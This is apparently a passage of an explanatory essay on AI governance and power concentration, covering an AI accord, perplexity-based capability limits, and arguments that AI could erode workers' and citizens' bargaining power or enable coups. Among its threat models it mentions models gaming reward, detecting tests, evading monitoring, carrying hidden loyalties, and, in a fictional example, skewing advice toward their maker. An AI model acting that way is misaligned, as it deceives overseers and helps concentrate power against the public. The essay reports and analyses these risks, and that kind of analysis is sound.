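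Trout therefore wants a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to watch the other developers. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it owned alone, because it would only be promising to pay itself.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. The larger difficulty is the amount of coverage. American owners of nuclear reactors have to pool their liability for accidents, and the pool covers about $16 billion, or 3 percent of the harm in the example.

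### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

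IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes passages from the one-page accord. In them, the signatories agree that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Each promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team will check these controls, an independent outside auditor will assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

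Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so each company can apparently choose an auditor and a method that suit it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law later. At the signing, Trump repeated that whoever wins the race wins and said there would probably be no second place. A company that believed this would find it hard to delay a model because of a bad audit.

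### A limit on how capable models may become

OpenAI has since proposed a limit on capability, which the accord lacks. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they can monitor AI better. Eight days later Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, extended the idea to a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise each limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

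They want to base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a text and pᵢ the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. With a probability of one in two, it would be 2. The part inside the brackets is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

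Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures in return. But he objected that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks by trial and error, and it can become far more capable while its loss stays the same.

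| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. That kind of training can teach a model to chase a high score in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining have recently misbehaved less, though they are better at noticing when they are being tested. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors who work inside the company, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

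Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. The disagreement over who would enforce a limit is more serious. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on an agreement among developers. Amodei, in an essay published the same day, wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

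Both companies put themselves at a disadvantage by publishing figures that are useful to competitors. But neither has bound itself to a limit, and as of early December 2026 there is no common limit.

### Customers, recruits and the test of the claim

Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful through ordinary competition. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. This fits Tsoy's model, in which businesses spend on safety to win customers from one another.

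The blogger thezvi finds this plausible but notes two weaknesses. People who want a job at Anthropic may name a practice because they think the company will like the answer. And Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, so it encourages others to race as well as to be careful. Recruits and customers also can't reward precautions they don't know about.

If AI developers cared only about their own advantage, they would protect customers well and strangers badly, give up expensive precautions when rivals caught up, and oppose laws that made them pay for harm. OpenAI's decision to stop testing for manipulation, its broken promise on computing power, and the campaign against SB 1047 all fit this prediction. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits too, but a company that cared about everyone might also have withdrawn it if it expected rivals to carry on.

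The claim explains safeguards against biological weapons less well. Few customers would pay more for a model because it refuses to help someone else make a biological weapon. A selfish company might still want such safeguards, since an attack traced to its model could destroy the company. But that means reputation and liability already give developers a reason to protect some outsiders, at least from harm that is obvious and easy to trace. They may offer less protection against slow, invisible harm like that from leaded petrol, which its makers sold for decades.

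A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because in Gan's model even entirely selfish labs would want a rule that slowed them all equally. Opposition is stronger evidence, because a company that neglected safety only out of fear of its rivals would have little reason to fight a modest disclosure law that applied to those rivals too. Meta and OpenAI fought SB 53, although companies may oppose state laws because they would prefer a single national one.

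Better evidence would come from a company that kept an expensive precaution after its competitors abandoned theirs. Anthropic has promised to do this for its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but not for the stronger protections it recommends for the whole industry.

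## Whether AI would remove what made past technologies spread

Mill owners needed spinners, power companies needed customers, and governments at war needed soldiers and taxpayers. These people could refuse to cooperate, which sometimes forced the owners and rulers to share the gains. Several writers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. If they are right, we can learn little from the history of steam or semiconductors about who will gain from AI. But no AI can yet replace people this completely, so their case rests mostly on reasoning and analogy.

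Suppose a company earns $10 million a year before wages, and would earn only $2 million without its staff. If the staff threatened to leave together, the company would pay them up to $8 million a year to stay. If AI could do their work for $1 million a year, the company would pay them no more than that, even though they would be as productive as before. Cheaper AI therefore reduces what people can demand as workers, even though it helps them as customers.

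The same reasoning applies to other people on whom owners and rulers depend.

| Group | What its members can refuse to do | What would end the need for them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Work | AI and robots that do nearly every job more cheaply |
| Customers | Buy | Owners who trade mainly with one another and with governments |
| Taxpayers | Earn and hand over taxable income | A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies |
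| Officials | Carry out orders | AI that runs the administration |
| Soldiers and police | Use force against the public | Automated weapons and surveillance |

### Knowledge that a company can own

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) explains why workers have had bargaining power. Most economically valuable knowledge has always been in people's heads. An employer can't confiscate it, and nobody can learn enough to run a whole industry alone. But once a company has captured that knowledge in software, the company can own, copy and sell it.

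Brynjolfsson draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an asset that others can't do without can demand more money and a say in decisions. For example, an engineer who alone understands a factory's machines can ask for higher pay and object to a dangerous schedule. If the owner trains a model on years of the engineer's repair notes, the engineer may lose influence over both pay and decisions.

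The danger comes from machines that replace people, which Brynjolfsson contrasts with machines that extend what people can do. A worker with a bulldozer is worth far more to an employer than one with a shovel, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. In the "trap," people without power have no way to improve their position. They might still be well off, since a fully automated economy could support generous payments to everyone. But they would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and could do little if the payments stopped.

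The distinction between replacing workers and extending their abilities is less secure than it sounds, because a tool that helps workers can also record how they do their jobs. Brynjolfsson found no occupation, among 950 studied, in which machine learning could do every task, but that finding predates ChatGPT and is no longer very reassuring.

If AI could replace workers completely, neither of the main explanations for British workers' gains after 1840 would apply. Unions would have no labour to withhold. In Robert Allen's model, wages caught up because owners had built so many machines that needed workers, whereas this kind of AI would not need them.

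### Governments that don't need taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from employers to governments and culture. It accepts that people influence governments by voting and companies by choosing what to buy, but argues that a less visible influence matters more: economies and governments have never been able to function without people. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

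In their account, nobody has to seize power. A company that replaces people with AI gains on its rivals, and so does a government that automates its army. Companies then use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that let them automate more. Redistribution may only move the problem, because if a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

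AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to educate its people. Say a year of schooling costs $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000. With a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $18,000. If AI did most work and the same schooling raised earnings by only $10,000, the government would get back $3,000. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school. It would have a stake in the success of data centres, but would no longer have what Olson called an encompassing interest in its people's prosperity.

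Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people become richer but have little influence. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while people do the tasks AI can't, then collapse before AI can do everything. This makes the theory hard to test early. Wages that kept rising after AI had taken over most of the work would be better evidence against it.

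The owners might lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI make decisions too quickly for people to check. In the December 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people in the debate opposed handing the future over to AI but recognised very strong forces pushing towards it.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil-rich states are the closest existing example of governments that can pay their bills without taxing their people much. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, argues that AI could have a similar effect on governments and companies everywhere. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, raises concerns beyond inequality of wealth. It argues that AI that replaces labour would make factories and data centres more important relative to people,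 and would give society less reason to care about people at all.

But oil money doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

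Eibl and Hertog attribute differences like this to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states to prevent one, while rulers who felt safe kept the money. This supports the argument about bargaining power, but it also shows that people can have such power without being economically useful. AI could weaken that power if, unlike oil, it let rulers detect opposition early and put down protests without soldiers.

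Norway found oil when it was already a stable democracy with capable officials. It saved much of the income in a public fund that is now worth over $300,000 per Norwegian. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. If AI is similar, existing democracies have a better chance than the comparison with Equatorial Guinea suggests.

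A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also doubted the scenario, because it requires AI progress to stop just when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous in other ways. The second objection bears more on how long such a society would last than on whether people would lose their bargaining power on the way to it.

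### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a more sudden danger. Even dictators need other people to run the army, the government and the economy. AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy, without that help. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

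Three things would make this easier. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI a hidden loyalty that its users and inspectors did not detect. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. All three require much better AI than existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it.

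Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several separate bodies. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no individual commands enough of it to overthrow the state. A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought thinks powerful people have good reason to agree on them early, while none of them knows who would otherwise win.

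Forethought also wants developers to put limits into their contracts with governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that such limits offer little protection if the government can punish a developer for insisting on them. They might be more effective if all the main developers insisted on the same terms.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how a few people could come to make all the important decisions while elections and courts continued. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Organisations of that size have to convince many people that their work is at least acceptable, but a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to.

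In Hadshar's fictional example, the United States merges its AI projects under a council of officials and company executives to stay ahead of China. Within a few years, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The council uses one company's AI to draft and assess its proposals, and the AI does this in ways that favour that company. Hardly anyone notices, because the public mostly relies on AI advisers from the same few companies. The executives don't need to take over openly, although they could.

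Hadshar also considers whether a country or company could become richer than everyone else combined. No country now produces more than about a quarter of the world's output. If a country with that share grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would need nearly 25 years to reach 99 percent of world output. A company that started with 1 percent would need about 40 years at the same rates. So this route depends on keeping rivals far behind for decades, or on growth much faster than 30 percent.

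Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats radical concentration as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences, and thinks a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom is also possible. Hadshar acknowledges that people might live in great material comfort under a few rulers. That outcome would count against the narrow-interest claim if the claim is about who gains, but would confirm it if the claim is about who has control.

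### Can rivals keep up?

One reply is that no group will keep powerful AI to itself long enough to dominate everyone else. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, and prices have fallen very quickly. In mathematics, three companies reached a similar level within about two months. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in October. *AI #196* reports that by late November Anthropic's Claude had helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Google was publishing proofs too.

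A four-month lag could matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hadshar gives this as one way a single developer could gain a lasting advantage, but accepts that the acceleration might be weak or end quickly.

Having the same model doesn't make two groups equally powerful, either. A trade union can download an open-weight model and run a few copies, while Google could run millions. A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the ability to run AI workers is much more concentrated than the knowledge of how to make them.

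Companies can also keep their best models for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that they will do this more as AI becomes able to do AI research, the scarcest and most expensive work in the industry. A company that used such AI privately could gain economic and political power before outsiders knew what it had. The paper recommends telling selected government agencies what these systems can do and limiting who inside the company may use them. It also examines more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and finds that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover internal use, so regulators may be able to act sooner than if they needed new laws.

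### How long replacement would take

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that institutions will have time to adapt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should continue to control, and that its largest effects on the economy will take decades. They consider electricity normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

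Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products and deciding to adopt them. The last and slowest stage is reorganising work. Factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with a large generator, and gained little. Developing the factory layouts, training and labour laws that made full use of electricity took about 40 years. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said that this last stage had not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

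Narayanan gave two main reasons. The first was that AI agents had become much more capable over about two years, but their reliability had increased by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can use it for those, but if it fails unpredictably on 30 percent, someone has to check all its work. The second was that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Even if AI did that third instantly, the engineer could finish only about 1.5 times as much, unless AI also helped decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

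In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proofs that followed in October and November make that hard to maintain for mathematics. But a computer can check a proof, and he had already predicted that AI would do best where success is easy to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The papers addressed AI research problems that have no single correct answer, so these problems resemble most management and politics more than mathematics does.

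The figures on business use of AI and on output per hour still point to slow adoption. Narayanan also points out that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although nearly a decade ago AI could already translate almost as well as people.

But slow adoption across the economy offers much less protection against a coup than against mass unemployment. Someone who wanted to seize power would need only a few institutions to adopt AI quickly, not every hospital and law firm. AI companies and armies have strong competitive reasons to move fast. Factories needed 40 years to adapt to electricity, but an army at war would probably not wait that long.

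Narayanan agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about where replacement would lead. He said that a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI did what its makers intended. But he thinks people can refuse that future and will have a couple of decades to establish the necessary rules. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that whoever refuses will lose to competitors who don't. This is Vinge's argument again, and it fails if governments can apply the same limits to all competitors.

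### Owners would still need a government

Another reply is that owners need other people to accept their authority. An AI company owns its data centres only because courts recognise its ownership and the police would remove anyone who occupied them. A company that no longer needed workers would still need the state, and the state could tax it.

Retired people show that a group can keep an income without working. They usually pay less tax than workers, yet democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote. Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old, and the owners of AI would have no similar reason to support people without jobs, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it shows that voters can keep their share after employers stop needing them, as long as the government keeps obeying election results.

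Whether AI would remove what made past technologies spread depends on whether governments still need human officials, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. The order of automation therefore matters. If AI takes over offices and factories while people still run the army and the courts, voters can make the owners share the gains. If governments automate their security forces first, people might lose political influence while they still have jobs.

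Hadshar expects the people who have power now, including voters and the media, to fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening. A ruler who felt completely secure might also have less reason to imprison critics, but Hadshar doesn't find that argument very convincing. Oil states are evidence against it, since the rulers who feared revolt were the ones who spent money on their people.

### One AI project or several

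Measures that reduce the danger of a race can increase the danger of concentrated power. A single developer would have no rival to beat, so it could take more time over safety. Hadshar accepts this, and adds that having one owner would make it easier to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. But people might take large risks to become that owner or to stop someone else from doing so. Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if there is only one leading project, and advises against merging projects unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Having several projects still carries a serious risk, because a head of state or chief executive could misuse one of them.

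A national project would also leave the race with other countries in place. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other country's military. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. An American victory could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend. A race makes this more likely because the government would have to develop the technology quickly and in secret, with little public debate about who should control it.

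In one of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. But the example leaves out the risk that the project's leaders would seize power at home. If Americans considered losing their own democracy just as bad, building would become the worse choice once that risk exceeded about 11 percent. The total risk would then be 10 percent plus 11 percent of the remaining 90, or about 20 percent.

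Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. If AI improves armies gradually rather than suddenly, rivals can keep up, which weakens both the case for racing and the threat the winner would pose to democracy.

Reducing the danger from an AI race doesn't necessarily require concentrating control of AI. In Gan's model, a common speed limit removes most of the danger while the three labs stay separate. A single owner would presumably choose the same pace, so merging the labs would make the race no safer in that model. But someone would have to enforce the limit, and Hadshar warns that government oversight that prevents a company from seizing power may make it easier for officials to do so. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic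 countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for any one enforcer to control everything, but it would also leave more places where someone could break the limit.

### What researchers and the public expect

Many AI researchers worry about concentrated power, but surveys have mostly measured their concern rather than how likely they think it is. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent answered "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent for AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. Respondents could give either answer even if they thought the outcome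 quite unlikely.

The forecasts in the same survey, by Grace and colleagues, depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Hadshar uses the earlier date for the automation of all human tasks. The researchers answered in 2023, so both forecasts predate the advances of 2026.

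*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examines why early signatories of the March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 signatories, received contributions from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. The indirect harms that contributors raised included concentration of power, job losses and environmental damage. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the letter's apocalyptic scenarios. Several blamed competition more than the developers' intentions. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, attributed the pace to "market and evolutionary forces and incentives toward power" as well as money. Because the contributors had all signed the letter, their answers are more useful for understanding their reasons than for estimating how common their views are among AI experts.

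Evidence about the public is less direct. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over how people and companies use AI in their lives. Someone could want that because a customer service chatbot annoyed them, without expecting a few people to gain control of the country.
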